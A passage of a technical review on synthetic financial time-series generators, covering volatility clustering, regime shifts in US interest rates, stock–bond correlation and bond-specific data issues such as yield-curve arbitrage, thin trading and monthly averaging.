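Neural generators do much better within a single trading day. In *CoFinDiff*, Tanaka, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) generated one-minute returns for Toyota shares with two GANs and a diffusion model that uses wavelet images. The table shows the average autocorrelation of absolute returns.

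| Lag in minutes | Real Toyota data | GARCH | Plain GAN | Wasserstein GAN | Diffusion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

All three neural models are close to the real data, and the diffusion model has no clear advantage over the Wasserstein GAN. The GARCH column provides little evidence about GARCH itself, because Tanaka and colleagues used textbook values of α = 0.1 and β = 0.8 instead of fitting the model to Toyota. These values give volatility shocks a half-life of under seven minutes. The figure of 0.02 at a lag of one minute is also hard to explain, since the equations imply about 0.14 for squared returns. Because the neural models generate each day separately, the table doesn't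 show whether turbulent days tend to follow one another.

The evidence on TimeGAN conflicts. Hounwanou and colleagues rate its temporal coherence as "excellent" and that of both the VAE and a GARCH-type model as "moderate", but they give no numerical scores for these ratings. Takahashi and Mizuno found that TimeGAN could not produce plausible one-minute returns for Apple shares, even after adjusting its settings. Quant GAN and two diffusion models passed their check for slowly fading volatility on the same data. The length of the series may explain the disagreement, since a trading day has 390 minutes and the S&P 500 windows had only 30 days.

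Hounwanou and colleagues also fitted a GARCH(1,1) model to each generated dataset and used it to forecast real volatility. The forecast error was 0.103 for TimeGAN data, 0.117 for the VAE and 0.124 for the GARCH-type generator. This ranking is odd because a GARCH model fitted to GARCH output should roughly recover the parameters of the original fit, so the GARCH-type generator should have been hard to beat. The errors are difficult to interpret without a forecast from a model fitted to real data for comparison.

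The leverage effect is still difficult to reproduce. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of adding noise, each with three schedules for increasing it. With the two standard types of noise, the leverage effect was weak or inconsistent. With noise proportional to the price, it appeared under all three schedules, and under two of them ρ(k) also declined about as slowly as in real stocks. They also needed a larger network, because at its original size it reproduced clustering reasonably well but not the leverage effect. A GAN from earlier work produced clustering that faded too quickly and no consistent leverage effect.

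These results come from plots, and the explanation is doubtful. Kim and colleagues argue that a price fall leads to larger noise, but noise proportional to the price would shrink after a fall.

Other studies mostly omit the leverage effect. Tanaka and colleagues check only fat tails and clustering, and Masi and colleagues test five other stylised facts. Hounwanou and colleagues list the leverage effect as a criterion but give no score for it. Plain GANs have trouble even with simpler structure. *Can GANs Learn the Stylized Facts of Financial Time Series?* (2024) reports that they only partly reproduce temporal patterns and largely miss the dependence between two related series.

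### Planting known mechanisms

Nobody can observe the true volatility of a real market, which makes it hard to tell why a model fails. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FinStressTS*, get around this by building artificial markets from known equations. Their benchmark has six families of mechanism:

- GARCH clustering
- volatility that depends on daily, weekly and monthly averages
- fat tails and outliers
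- regime switching
- jumps that make further jumps more likely
- long quiet stretches with occasional bursts

Each family has five settings, for a total of 30 environments, each with 50 series of 2,000 steps. Sun and colleagues used them to test 15 forecasting models, so the benchmark evaluates forecasters, not generators.

Simple linear models usually beat transformers at predicting the next return. In the basic GARCH environment, a one-lag linear model had an average absolute error of 0.797 standard deviations, while the transformers ranged from 0.804 to 0.863. The expected return in that environment is constant, so past returns don't help predict the next one. Always forecasting the mean of a normal distribution gives an error of √(2/π), or about 0.798 standard deviations. The linear model did well because its forecasts stayed close to the mean, and the transformers did worse because they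 fit some of the noise.

Forecasting the whole distribution of the next return is a better test of clustering, because the spread is predictable. DeepAR, a recurrent network that outputs a mean and a spread for each step, came first in 24 of the 30 environments. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its similarity to GARCH, so the result partly reflects how they built the environments. More flexible models did better in some environments with regime switching or sparse jumps, but they needed two to three times as much data to become competitive.

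*Deep-MKV-TS* (El Boustany, Alouadi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to generators. In its artificial market, a large early fall in price has no immediate effect but raises volatility after a fixed delay. Its method starts from a conventional volatility model and trains a network to correct it. On series of 128, 256 and 512 steps, the correction removed between 32% and 62% of the conventional model's error in the distribution of outcomes, but only 3% to 7% of its error in dependence over time. Training the same network directly increased the error in dependence over time at every length, and two of the four runs at 512 steps failed.

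The experiment also shows that a generator can score better on the usual measure of clustering, the autocorrelation of absolute returns, while reproducing a delayed effect less accurately. At 512 steps, a more flexible generator called SBTS reduced the error in this autocorrelation from 0.032 to 0.023 but increased the error in the dependence between the early and late parts of the series from 0.67 to 0.82.

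A model can also score well on autocorrelation but produce the wrong amount of volatility. In a separate test on a market with randomly varying volatility, El Boustany and colleagues found that CSDI, a diffusion model, had an autocorrelation error of 0.011, compared with 0.068 for the conventional model. However, CSDI's error in the distribution of volatility was more than twice the conventional model's.

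### Why monthly data show so little

Most of the clustering visible in daily returns disappears in monthly returns, partly because a month is long compared with the life of a shock. With 21 trading days in a month, the 34-day half-life in the GARCH example is only 1.6 months.

The larger part is that a monthly return is a poor measure of the month's volatility. A month with several large rises and equally large falls can end with a return near zero. In the GARCH example, the correlation between the squared returns of successive months is only 0.12. The correlation is 0.63 when each month is measured by the sum of its squared daily returns, so volatility is still clustered from month to month, though monthly returns show little of it.

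Monthly clustering is also hard to detect in a ten-year record. If the 120 months were independent, chance alone would produce sample autocorrelations of up to about ±0.18, so a true value of 0.12 would usually go undetected. Ten years of daily data narrow that range to ±0.04, far below the daily value of 0.21. A generator of monthly series could therefore have no clustering and still match the real record on this test.

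## Regime shifts

In the GARCH model, ω, α and β are fixed, so variance returns to the same long-run level after a burst of volatility. A regime shift changes these parameters, and a trading rule that made money for years can then start losing money.

### The Markov-switching model

In 1989 the economist James Hamilton proposed a model of recessions in which the economy jumps between hidden states. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, gives the simplest version:

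y_t = m(s_t) + ε_t

Prob(s_t = j | s_{t−1} = i) = p_ij

Here y_t is the observed variable, s_t is the regime (1 or 2), m(1) and m(2) are the averages of y in the two regimes, and ε_t is normal noise. The chance of a switch depends only on the current regime, so a regime that has lasted ten years is no more likely to end next month than one that has just begun. Regime i lasts 1/(1 − p_ii) periods on average. For the US economy, Hamilton puts average annual growth in expansions at 4.5% and the chance that an expansion continues into the next quarter at 95%. Expansions therefore last 20 quarters, or five years, on average. Richer versions also let volatility and correlations switch.

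Nobody observes s_t, so a trader has to infer it. Let q_t be the probability of regime 2 given the data up to period t. Before the new observation arrives, the probability of regime 2 is

π_t = p₂₂·q_{t−1} + p₁₂·(1 − q_{t−1}),

and Bayes's rule then gives

q_t = π_t·f₂(y_t) / [π_t·f₂(y_t) + (1 − π_t)·f₁(y_t)],

where f₁ and f₂ are the probability densities of y in each regime.

Even a trader who knows the model exactly can be late to recognise a new regime. Suppose monthly yield changes average zero in a steady regime and +0.2 percentage points in a regime of rising rates. The standard deviation is 0.2 points in both, and each regime lasts 60 months on average. If the steady regime certainly held last month and yields now rise by 0.4 points, the probability of the rising regime is only 7%. A second rise of 0.4 points takes it to 29%, and a third to 66%. By then a bond with a duration of 10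 has lost about 12% of its price.

### Switching, drift and new regimes

Hamilton's two-state chain switches between the same regimes, so each past spell of rising rates provides evidence about the next one. A generator can simulate such a market once its training data includes a few spells of each regime.

Drift is a gradual change. In the smooth-transition models that Hamilton describes, the coefficients move from one set of values to another as an observed variable z crosses a threshold c. The weight on the new set is 1/(1 + e^(−γ(z − c))), where a small γ makes the change gradual. In a short record, drift is hard to distinguish from a switch with noise around it.

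A regime can also be new. The econometrician Siddhartha Chib's change-point model allows for this by never returning to an old regime. At each break it draws new parameters, perhaps from a distribution centred on the old ones. Hamilton comments that it is unclear how to forecast with this model. Later researchers proposed learning the size and timing of future breaks from those of past breaks, which requires a record with enough breaks.

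### US interest rates from 2013 to 2023

All three kinds of change appear in eleven years of US data. The policy rate in the table is the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, which the central bank steers. Its target ranges come from the Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations*. The ten-year yields are the Federal Reserve's monthly averages for zero-coupon bonds, which make a single payment at maturity.

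| Period | Policy rate | Range of the ten-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to November 2015 | 0–0.25% | 1.79% to 3.07% |
| December 2015 to December 2018 | nine rises, to 2.25–2.50% | 1.54% to 3.15% |
| January 2019 to February 2020 | three cuts, to 1.50–1.75% | 1.52% to 2.70% |
| March 2020 to February 2022 | two cuts, to 0–0.25% | 0.63% to 2.01% |
| March 2022 to July 2023 | eleven rises, to 5.25–5.50% | 2.18% to 4.04% |
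| August to October 2023 | unchanged | 4.16% to 4.87% |

The federal funds rate rose in quarter-point steps from 2015 to 2018, which looks like drift. Its return to zero in March 2020 was a switch to a regime already in the record, although the cause was new. The Chicago Fed's *The Federal Funds Rate* attributes the 2019 cuts to global developments and muted inflation, and the 2020 cuts to the pandemic.

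A generator trained on data from 2013 to 2021 had no examples of market conditions like those from March 2022 onwards. The largest monthly rise in the ten-year yield in the training data was 0.42 percentage points, and four months in 2022 and 2023 exceeded it. The largest twelve-month rise in the training data was 1.04 percentage points, compared with 2.40 in the year to October 2022. From September 2022, the yield stayed above its highest level in the training data.

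An agent trained on those nine years could learn to buy whenever the ten-year yield passes 3%, a rule that would later have lost money. The yield rose above 3% in two episodes, peaking in December 2013 and October 2018, and each time it fell by more than a percentage point within 13 months of the peak. In June 2022, an agent following the rule would have bought a ten-year zero-coupon bond at a yield of 3.22%. By October 2023, with the yield at 4.87%, the bond would have lost about 9% of its value.

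Whether a regime is new depends on where the record starts. The Federal Reserve's series begins in 1980, and the yield reached 14.41% in September 1981, so 4.87% would not have been unusual for a generator trained on the full series. But those older yields came from a different economy. A longer record also needs updating. FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* gives an average ten-year yield of 5.13% for October 2026, higher than in any month from 2013 to 2023, though the two series measure the yield slightly differently.

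### Stocks and bonds

The correlation between stock and bond returns determines how well bonds cushion a fall in stocks, and its sign has changed. Molenaar, Sénéchal and colleagues (2024) report in *Empirical Evidence on the Stock–Bond Correlation* that the US correlation averaged 0.35 from 1970 to 1999 and −0.29 from 2000 to 2023. They calculate that a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds has an annual volatility of 10.5% with the earlier correlation and 8.4% with the later one, if nothing else changes.

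The sign of the relationship between stock and bond returns may have changed again. Campbell, Pflueger and Viceira (2026), in *Bond-Stock Comovements*, measure how much government bonds move for each 1% move in stocks. This figure was negative for most of the period after 2000 in the United States, Britain and the eurozone, but rose above zero in 2023 to 2025. They say it is too early to tell whether this will last. Alankar, Maymin and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach*, find that the stock-bond correlation over 126-day windows averaged −0.11 from 2003 to 2026 but peaked earlier, at +0.52, during the 2022 episode. Adrian, Kramer and Malik (2026), in the International Monetary Fund article *Stock-Bond Diversification Offers Less Protection From Market Selloffs*, date the turning point to around the end of 2019.

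The disagreement is partly due to method. Campbell and colleagues average over twelve quarters, which makes any change appear later, while Adrian and colleagues concentrate on sharp sell-offs. Anyone labeling the regimes in a training set still has to choose a date for the change.

It's also unclear whether the recent period is a return to the old regime. Before 2000, bonds and stocks moved together mainly because of inflation. Campbell and colleagues find that the rise in their correlation since 2023 owes much more to real yields, meaning yields after inflation. A generator that treated the two periods as one regime because the correlation is positive in both would mix different causes.

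### Counting regimes instead of months

If regimes last five years on average, ten years of data contain about two switches. If switches occur independently at a constant rate, the standard deviation of their count is the square root of its mean, so a count of two has a relative error of √2/2, or about 70%. Observing two switches in ten years gives an estimated rate of 0.2 a year, with a 95% range of 0.024 to 0.72, so the average regime could last anywhere from 1.4 to 41 years. There is also a 14% chance that ten years contain no switch, and the data would then show no evidence of regimes. Reducing the error to 10% would take 100 switches, or 500 years of data.

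Daily prices don't help with this. Suppose each regime has its own average yield, and these averages vary with a standard deviation of τ. Within a regime, yields vary around the average with a standard deviation of σ. With K regimes of n observations each, and treating the variation within a regime as independent, the estimate of the long-run average yield has a variance of

τ²/K + σ²/(K·n).

With τ = 1 point, σ = 0.3 points and three regimes of 40 months, the standard error is 0.578 points. Replacing each month with 21 daily observations reduces it to 0.577 points. A researcher who treated all 120 months as independent would report a standard error of about 0.10 points.

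The useful sample size for anything that differs between regimes is therefore the number of regimes. More frequent data only improve estimates of what happens inside a regime, such as its volatility. Molenaar and colleagues similarly consider even 20 years of data of little help in understanding what drives the correlation between stocks and bonds, and they use US data back to 1875.

### What happens in a pooled history

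Most generators train on the whole record at once, without information about which regime each month belongs to, so they may blend the regimes. If volatilities are constant throughout, a generator that matches the stock–bond correlation for all of 1970 to 2023 has a target of about 0.07, which is not close to the correlation in either period. It would score perfectly on the pooled statistic, but the 60/40 portfolio would have a volatility of about 9.6% in the generated data, which understates the risk in one regime and overstates it in the other.

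A flexible generator can avoid blending regimes by producing some series from each, but it may then leave out the rare one. The record from January 2013 to December 2023 contains 109 windows of 24 months. The policy rate rose for 17 months, from March 2022 to July 2023, so no window lies entirely within that period, and only six contain all of it.

A GAN could leave out those six windows and reproduce the rest in the right proportions. Even an ideal discriminator, shown equal numbers of real and generated windows, would then classify only 53% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The generator would therefore get only a weak training signal to restore the missing regime, although that regime may matter most to a bondholder.

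Forecasting models also seem to have difficulty with regime switches. In artificial markets, Sun and colleagues found that some models performed well with steady volatility clustering but much worse when regimes switched. More training data helped mainly when the models had to learn hidden regimes or complicated distributions.

### Regime labels

Conditional generation gives the network a description c of the desired market along with the noise. During training, c describes the real series, for example "rising rates". Afterwards the user chooses c. In a diffusion model, a common method called classifier-free guidance trains one network to predict the noise both with and without the description, then combines the two predictions:

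prediction = ε(x) + w·[ε(x, c) − ε(x)].

With w = 1, the model follows the description. A larger w exaggerates whatever distinguishes the described regime from the average. Wang and Ventre list models that use regime labels in this way, including one for exchange-traded funds and another that generates Treasury futures under conditions the user specifies.

Labeling the regimes prevents them from blending and lets the user request the rare one as often as needed. But someone has to decide how many regimes there are. The usual way to compare two regimes against three is a likelihood-ratio test, but Hamilton explains that the standard version is invalid here. If the third regime doesn't exist, its parameters have no true values for the estimates to approach.

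Labels also tend to use hindsight. Marking March 2022 as the start of a new regime is easy after seeing the following 17 months. An agent that receives the label during training has this information from the regime's first day, whereas the trader in the earlier example assigned the regime a probability of 7% after the first month. Withholding the label from the agent solves this problem, but the generator still has only those 17 months of data to learn the regime from. A regime that has never occurred has no labelled examples.

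### Macroeconomic conditions

The generator can receive variables such as inflation, growth and the policy rate instead of a regime label. In one version of Hamilton's model, the transition probabilities p_ij similarly depend on observed variables, so high inflation, for example, could make a low-rate regime more likely to end. Unlike labels, continuous variables can also describe situations between those in the record.

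A generator that produces yields from economic data works only if the relationship between the two stays the same. In 2019, US inflation averaged 1.4% and the ten-year yield averaged 2.2%, according to the Federal Reserve's figures. In the second half of 2021, inflation averaged 5.3%, but the yield was only 1.5%. A generator trained on those two periods would learn that higher inflation goes with lower yields. A straight line through the two averages gives a yield of 1.2% when inflation is 7.1%, its level in June 2022. The actual yield that month was 3.2%.

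Outside the historical record, a neural network may continue the last slope or flatten out, depending on its design, and two networks that fit the record equally well can disagree. There is no obvious way to choose between them. Wang and Ventre note that researchers usually judge conditional generators by whether the output responds correctly to the condition. For a condition outside the record, there are no real series to compare with the output.

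A longer history would contain more episodes of high inflation, but the relationship between inflation and the stock–bond correlation may have changed between them. Molenaar and colleagues found that inflation and real interest rates explained 39% of the variation in the US stock–bond correlation after 1951 and 1% before. In 1951 an agreement with the Treasury restored the Federal Reserve's independence, and central banks increasingly adjusted interest rates to counter booms and slumps. A generator conditioned on inflation but not on how the central bank responds to it would miss this change.

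### Stress scenarios

The designer can also specify the event directly, for example yields rising by 2.5 percentage points within a year while stocks fall by 20%. Adrian and colleagues want regulators' stress tests to include a breakdown of the usual correlations, because models calibrated on past correlations may underestimate new risks. An agent can train on such scenarios even if the historical record contains nothing similar.

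The weakness is that the designer has to choose the scenario's details and frequency, and the frequency can determine what the agent learns. In the earlier example, a nine-year Treasury bond lost 1.71% in a month when its yield rose by 0.25 points and earned 0.25% when the yield was unchanged. Suppose these are the only two outcomes and the agent cannot tell in advance which is coming. Holding the bond is profitable if fewer than about 13% of training months are bad, and unprofitable otherwise. The record contains only two switches in ten years, too few to establish whether the realistic share of bad months is above or below 13%.

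### Can a generator supply an unseen regime?

Supporters of synthetic data say one of its main attractions is that it can go beyond the historical record. For example, Choudhary and colleagues added artificial crashes to an agent's training, and Wang and Ventre built a model that generates order books, the lists of outstanding buy and sell orders, under hypothetical regimes of trend, volatility and liquidity. Supporters argue that waiting for each regime to occur is needlessly expensive, because the agent would then first experience it while trading real money.

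The opposing view is that a generator contains no information beyond its data and its assumptions. Information theory supports this with a result called the data-processing inequality. Let θ be the true process that generates prices, H the real history and S the synthetic data. If the generator has access only to H, then

I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; H),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Neither a larger network nor a million generated decades can change this. Any further information about an unseen regime has to come from the designer.

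Synthetic data can still be useful despite the inequality. An agent may extract only part of what the history contains, and practice on many variations of it can help the agent use more. Assumptions can also be correct outside the range of the training data. The duration rule applies at a yield of 8% even if no yield in that data exceeded 3.15%. Economic theory can supply broader assumptions. Campbell and colleagues conclude that bonds and stocks tend to fall together when supply shocks threaten to raise inflation and the central bank fights inflation hard. In 2021 a designer could have used such a theory or pre-2000 history to write a scenario similar to 2022, although a generator trained only on data since 2013 had little basis for producing one.

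The case for synthetic regimes is strongest when the new regime is a more extreme or rearranged version of something in the record, such as a deeper crash, and weakest when the underlying relationships change, for example when bonds no longer rise as stocks fall. An agent trained on a wide range of invented regimes may still cope with such a change, but it would probably trade more cautiously in ordinary years.

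Testing this requires a real regime that began after the designer had fixed both the generator and the scenarios. The period from March 2022 would qualify for a system completed in 2021. That period counts as one observation of whether the agent can handle new regimes, however many trading days it contains.

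## How bond data differ from stock data

Cont's list of eleven stylised facts is based mostly on stock and currency data. Some of the facts also hold for bonds, while others weaken or change sign. Bonds also have features that stocks lack, such as a final repayment date and a price closely tied to those of similar bonds. The list includes none of these features, so a generator can reproduce all eleven facts and still produce bonds that could not exist.

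### The usual facts

*Equity Tail Risk in the Treasury Bond Market* (Rubin and Ruzzi, 2020) gives figures for monthly returns on zero-coupon US Treasury bonds from 1996 to 2018, after subtracting the one-month interest rate.

| Maturity | Kurtosis | Skewness | Correlation with the previous month's return |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 7.5 | 1.39 | 0.21 |
| 2 years | 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 5 years | 3.8 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
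| 10 years | 5.0 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Returns have fatter tails than a normal distribution at every maturity. If they were normal, a sample of 275 months would usually have a kurtosis within 0.6 of 3. Autocorrelation is absent only in the longer bonds. Chance alone would produce correlations of up to about ±0.12, so the autocorrelation in one- and two-year bonds is probably real. This may be partly because central banks often change interest rates in a series of small steps.

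Bonds do not share the gain/loss asymmetry of stocks, which have larger losses than gains. Long Treasuries have almost symmetrical returns, and one-year bonds have larger gains than losses. Rubin and Ruzzi link large drops in short-term yields, which raise bond prices, to fears of a stock market crash, when investors move money into Treasuries. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* reports fatter tails on the loss side for every asset group, but these groups mix ten-year government bonds with commodities and currencies, so the result may not apply to bonds alone.

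The leverage effect is also weak or absent in bond data. Sheppard (2003) found that volatility responds asymmetrically to gains and losses in national stock indices, but found little evidence of this in bond indices.

Bond data also show volatility clustering. *Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (2026) describes a calm period in 2018 and 2019, a spike in early 2020 and high volatility in 2022 and 2023, though it bases this on a plot, and the index combines government and corporate bonds. *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* finds that the autocorrelation of absolute returns at lag k fades slowly, roughly as k^(−0.38) in monthly data and k^(−0.45) in daily data, but it pools bonds with other assets. It tests the link between trading volume and volatility only on minute-by-minute data, which include no bonds.

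Most of these results also apply to changes in yields, but yield levels behave quite differently. By the duration rule, returns and yield changes have similar kurtosis and clustering but opposite skewness. One-year bond returns are positively skewed, so short-term yields fall more abruptly than they rise.

### Persistent yields and changing volatility

A simple model of a monthly yield y is

y_{t+1} = μ + φ·(y_t − μ) + ε_{t+1},

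where μ is the long-run average and ε is a random shock. If φ is 1, the yield is a random walk and never tends to return to any level. If φ is 0.99, half of any gap from the average remains after 69 months. A generator has to choose between these cases, but ten years of data can hardly tell them apart. The usual estimate of φ is also biased downwards. With a true value of 0.99 and 120 months of data, it averages about 0.96, which implies a half-life of only 17 months. A generator fitted this way would pull high yields back too quickly, and an agent would learn that buying after a rise in yields is safer than it really is.

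Over short periods, a forecast that yields will not change is hard to beat. Mohanty (2026), in *Tail Instability and Scale Control in Conditional Normalizing Flows*, trained a neural network to predict daily changes in Treasury yields at eleven maturities. Over five test periods, its squared error was only 1% lower than that of a no-change forecast, a difference that could be due to chance.

Volatility may also depend on the level of yields. Many models make the standard deviation of the next change proportional to y^γ, where y is the current yield. If γ = 0, the standard deviation is constant, and if γ = 1, it doubles when the yield doubles. In 1992 K. C. Chan, Andrew Karolyi, Francis Longstaff and Anthony Sanders estimated γ at about 1.5 for one-month US Treasury bills, which would make volatility 2.8 times as high at a yield of 6% as at 3%. The formula does not work for negative yields,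 which Japan and much of Europe have had. Volatility can also differ at similar yields. The US ten-year yield passed 3% in both 2018 and 2022, but the bond market was calm in 2018 and volatile in 2022.

### A curve that moves together

Stocks in the same industry can move in opposite directions for months, but a nine-year and a ten-year Treasury bond cannot drift far apart. In Rubin and Ruzzi's data, the correlation between returns is 0.98 for seven- and ten-year bonds and 0.55 for one- and ten-year bonds. They note that three factors generally explain over 99% of the variation in yields: the yield curve's level, its slope from short to long maturities, and its curvature, which moves the middle relative to the ends.

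The Nelson–Siegel model writes the yield at maturity τ as

y(τ) = β₀ + β₁·L₁(τ) + β₂·L₂(τ),

L₁(τ) = (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ),

L₂(τ) = L₁(τ) − e^(−λτ).

Here β₀ is the level, β₁ controls the slope, β₂ controls the curvature, and λ sets how quickly the slope and curvature effects fade with maturity. Raising β₀ by one point raises every yield by one point. With λ = 0.6 and maturities in years, raising β₁ by one point raises the shortest yields by almost one point, the one-year yield by 0.75 points and the ten-year yield by 0.17 points. At the same λ, β₂ has its largest effect at about three years.

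A generator that treats each maturity separately can create arbitrage, meaning a riskless profit. If it gives a nine-year zero-coupon bond a yield of 4.0% and a ten-year one a yield of 3.5%, the nine-year bond costs $70.26 per $100 of face value and the ten-year bond $70.89. A trader could sell the ten-year bond short, buy the nine-year bond and keep the 63-cent difference. After nine years the trader would receive $100, hold it as cash for a year and use it to repay the borrowed bond. A reinforcement-learning agent would quickly find such trades and learn little else. Smaller errors also matter, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in the ten-year yield changes the implied interest rate for the tenth year by about one percentage point.

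A smooth yield curve can still allow arbitrage, depending on how it moves over time. If a single source of risk drove all bonds, their expected excess returns would have to be proportional to their volatilities. Otherwise, a trader could combine two bonds so that their risks cancelled and keep the difference in return. Real bonds have several sources of risk, so the ratio of expected excess return to volatility can vary. In Rubin and Ruzzi's data, it falls from 0.65 for one-year bonds to 0.46 for ten-year bonds. The standard Nelson–Siegel model does not rule out arbitrage over time, but a later version does, by adding a correction that depends on maturity.

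### Bonds that age

A bond's price moves towards face value as maturity approaches, whereas a share has no maturity date. The nine-year Treasury bond from the first section, with its 3% coupon, was worth about $925 at a market yield of 4%. If the yield stayed at 4%, the price would rise to about $955 with five years left, $990 with one year left and $1,000 at maturity. Its volatility would also shrink. A rise in yields from 4% to 5% lowers the price by about 7% with nine years left, but only about 1% with one year left. The early and late parts of one bond's price history therefore follow different distributions, and a generator cannot treat them as interchangeable.

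Researchers usually avoid this problem by working with constant-maturity yields, such as the yield of whatever bond has ten years left. But nobody can hold a constant-maturity bond, because a ten-year bond becomes a nine-year bond after a year. If ten-year zero-coupon bonds yield 4.0%, nine-year ones yield 3.9% and the curve does not change, an investor who buys the ten-year bond earns 4.9% over the year. The extra 0.9 points come from the slope of the curve, and an agent trained on a single series of ten-year yields would miss them. They amount to less than 0.1 points a month, far smaller than a typical monthly price move, but they add up over years of holding bonds.

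### Default and credit spreads

A corporate bond's credit spread is its yield minus that of a government bond with similar maturity. It compensates investors for possible default, among other risks. The spread can jump when a company announces bad news, even if government yields do not move. A bond with a duration of 5 loses about 10% of its value if its spread rises by two percentage points overnight.

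Default risk also makes a bond's possible losses much larger than its possible gains. Suppose a bond has a 98% chance of returning 5% over a year and a 2% chance of defaulting and losing 60%. Its average return is 3.7%, its skewness is −6.9 and its kurtosis is 48. A ten-year history of this bond would have an 82% chance of containing no default, and a generator trained on such a history would learn that the bond always returns 5%. Pooling many companies provides more defaults to learn from, but defaults tend to cluster in recessions, so there are fewer independent examples than defaults. A generator needs to reproduce this clustering, or a diversified portfolio will look safer than it is.

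### Thin trading

Corporate bonds mostly trade through dealers instead of on an exchange. *Priced risk in corporate bonds* (2026) notes that trading costs are much higher than for stocks and vary considerably. Many bonds trade rarely, and *A closed formula for illiquid corporate bonds* (2019) observes that several days may pass without a market price. A database may then repeat the last price, or a dealer may supply an estimate that is slow to reflect news.

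Consider an index of many bonds whose true values all move together. Each bond has a probability π of not trading on a given day, and the index uses its last traded price. If r_t is the true return and R_t the reported one, then

R_t = (1 − π)·r_t + π·R_{t−1}.

With π = 0.5, a 1% rise in true values shows up as 0.5% on the first day, 0.25% on the second and 0.125% on the third. If the true returns have no autocorrelation, the reported returns have an autocorrelation of 0.5, and their volatility is 58% of the true volatility.

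A generator that imposed zero autocorrelation would therefore not reproduce the reported index. But an agent trained on an accurate copy of the index would see a 0.5% rise, buy at the stale price and collect the rest of the rise over the following days, even though no dealer would sell at that price. One solution is to generate the true values and the reported prices separately, so that the agent sees the reported prices but trades at the true value plus a realistic cost. In a thin market, that cost should include the effect of the agent's own orders on the price.

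The sign of the autocorrelation depends on the kind of data. When a single bond goes untraded, its recorded returns are zero until the next trade, when the price catches up. This pattern does not by itself create positive autocorrelation. Recorded trades also alternate between the dealer's buying and selling prices, which makes successive returns negatively correlated. *On the correlation analysis of illiquid stocks* (Raïssi, 2020) shows that zero returns can make estimates of autocorrelation misleading, especially if their frequency changes over time, and recommends focusing on the nonzero returns. The same problem should arise with bonds.

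### Monthly averages

Averaging prices over time is another source of false autocorrelation, and it affects even the most heavily traded government bonds. In 1960 the economist Holbrook Working showed that the changes between successive averages of a random walk are autocorrelated.

Suppose a yield follows a random walk with three observations a month. The change from one monthly average to the next is a weighted sum of the five steps between them, with weights of 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The next monthly change also uses the last two of these steps, now with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. If each step has a variance of 1, then:

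- the variance of each monthly change is 1/9 + 4/9 + 1 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 19/9
- the covariance of successive changes is (2/3)(1/3) + (1/3)(2/3) = 4/9
- the autocorrelation is (4/9)/(19/9) = 4/19, or 0.21.

With m observations a month, the same calculation gives

variance = (2m² + 1)/(3m),

covariance = (m² − 1)/(6m),

autocorrelation = (m² − 1)/(2·(2m² + 1)).

If daily changes are uncorrelated, averaging over a month of 21 trading days gives consecutive monthly changes a correlation of 0.249, which approaches ¼ as the number of days grows. Changes two or more months apart remain uncorrelated. Averaging also makes the changes about 18% less volatile than those from one month-end to the next.

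The monthly Treasury yields on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, are averages over business days, as are the Federal Reserve's ten-year yields for 2013 to 2023 quoted in the previous section. FRED also averages by default when a user converts a daily series to monthly. Rubin and Ruzzi use month-end yields, and the autocorrelation for their ten-year bonds is 0.03, far below 0.25.

An agent trained on monthly average yields would learn that a rise of 0.20 points predicts another rise of about 0.05 the next month. It could not profit from this, because the predicted rise has usually happened by the end of the month, before the average is known. Training on month-end yields avoids the problem.

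### Generators built for bonds

Apart from the CausalGAN study covered in the next section, at least five papers test generators on data from government bonds, Treasury futures or swaps. None of the five runs a trading strategy on real prices.

*Generating the Term Structure of Interest Rates with Diffusion Models* (Fukunishi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses 11,185 daily yield curves for the yen, dollar and pound, calculated from swap rates, the fixed rates that banks exchange for a floating overnight rate. Each curve has 120 maturities, from three months to 30 years. The model generates curves to match the currency, short-term interest rate and inflation rate that the user specifies.

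Fukunishi and colleagues compare the average generated curve with the real average for the same month. For the dollar in April 2020, the basic model was off by 90 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Adding the growth of central bank asset purchases as a condition reduced the error to 2 basis points. But April 2020 was in the training data, and several economic indicators together may almost identify the month, so the model could be reproducing the curve from its training data instead of inferring it.

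They also trained a version on data up to the end of 2023 and gave it the actual economic conditions of later months. Its average curves missed the actual ones by up to about 50 basis points for the yen and 100 for the pound, while its dollar curves stayed close for about six months.

The main model generates individual curves with no link from one day to the next, so its output has no volatility clustering or autocorrelation to check. Another version generates changes over two months, but some of its curves moved in the wrong direction. Either version would need another model of how curves change from day to day before an agent could train on it.

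*TF-CoDiT* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) generates synthetic daily prices, trading volume and open interest (the number of outstanding contracts) for Chinese Treasury futures with maturities of two to 30 years. These futures are exchange-traded contracts to buy or sell a government bond at a set price on a later date. The model separates the series into slow and fast components, compresses them with a variational autoencoder and generates new compressed series by diffusion. A language model does the denoising, guided by a written description of market conditions.

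Zhang and colleagues tested the model on the last 200 days of data, for periods of 8 to 128 days. They measured only the average squared and absolute differences between generated and real prices, which suit a forecast better than a generator. If returns are unpredictable and have variance s², a perfect generator that draws independently from the right distribution has an expected squared error of 2s². A flat line at the average has an expected squared error of only s², even though it has no volatility.

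The written descriptions make the scores harder to interpret because they appear to summarise the same days that the model is generating. They include yield movements, support levels and the tone of trading. Without them, the average squared error over 32 days rose from about 0.30 to 0.44. The model may be good at turning a market report back into prices, which is a different task from generating a plausible new market.

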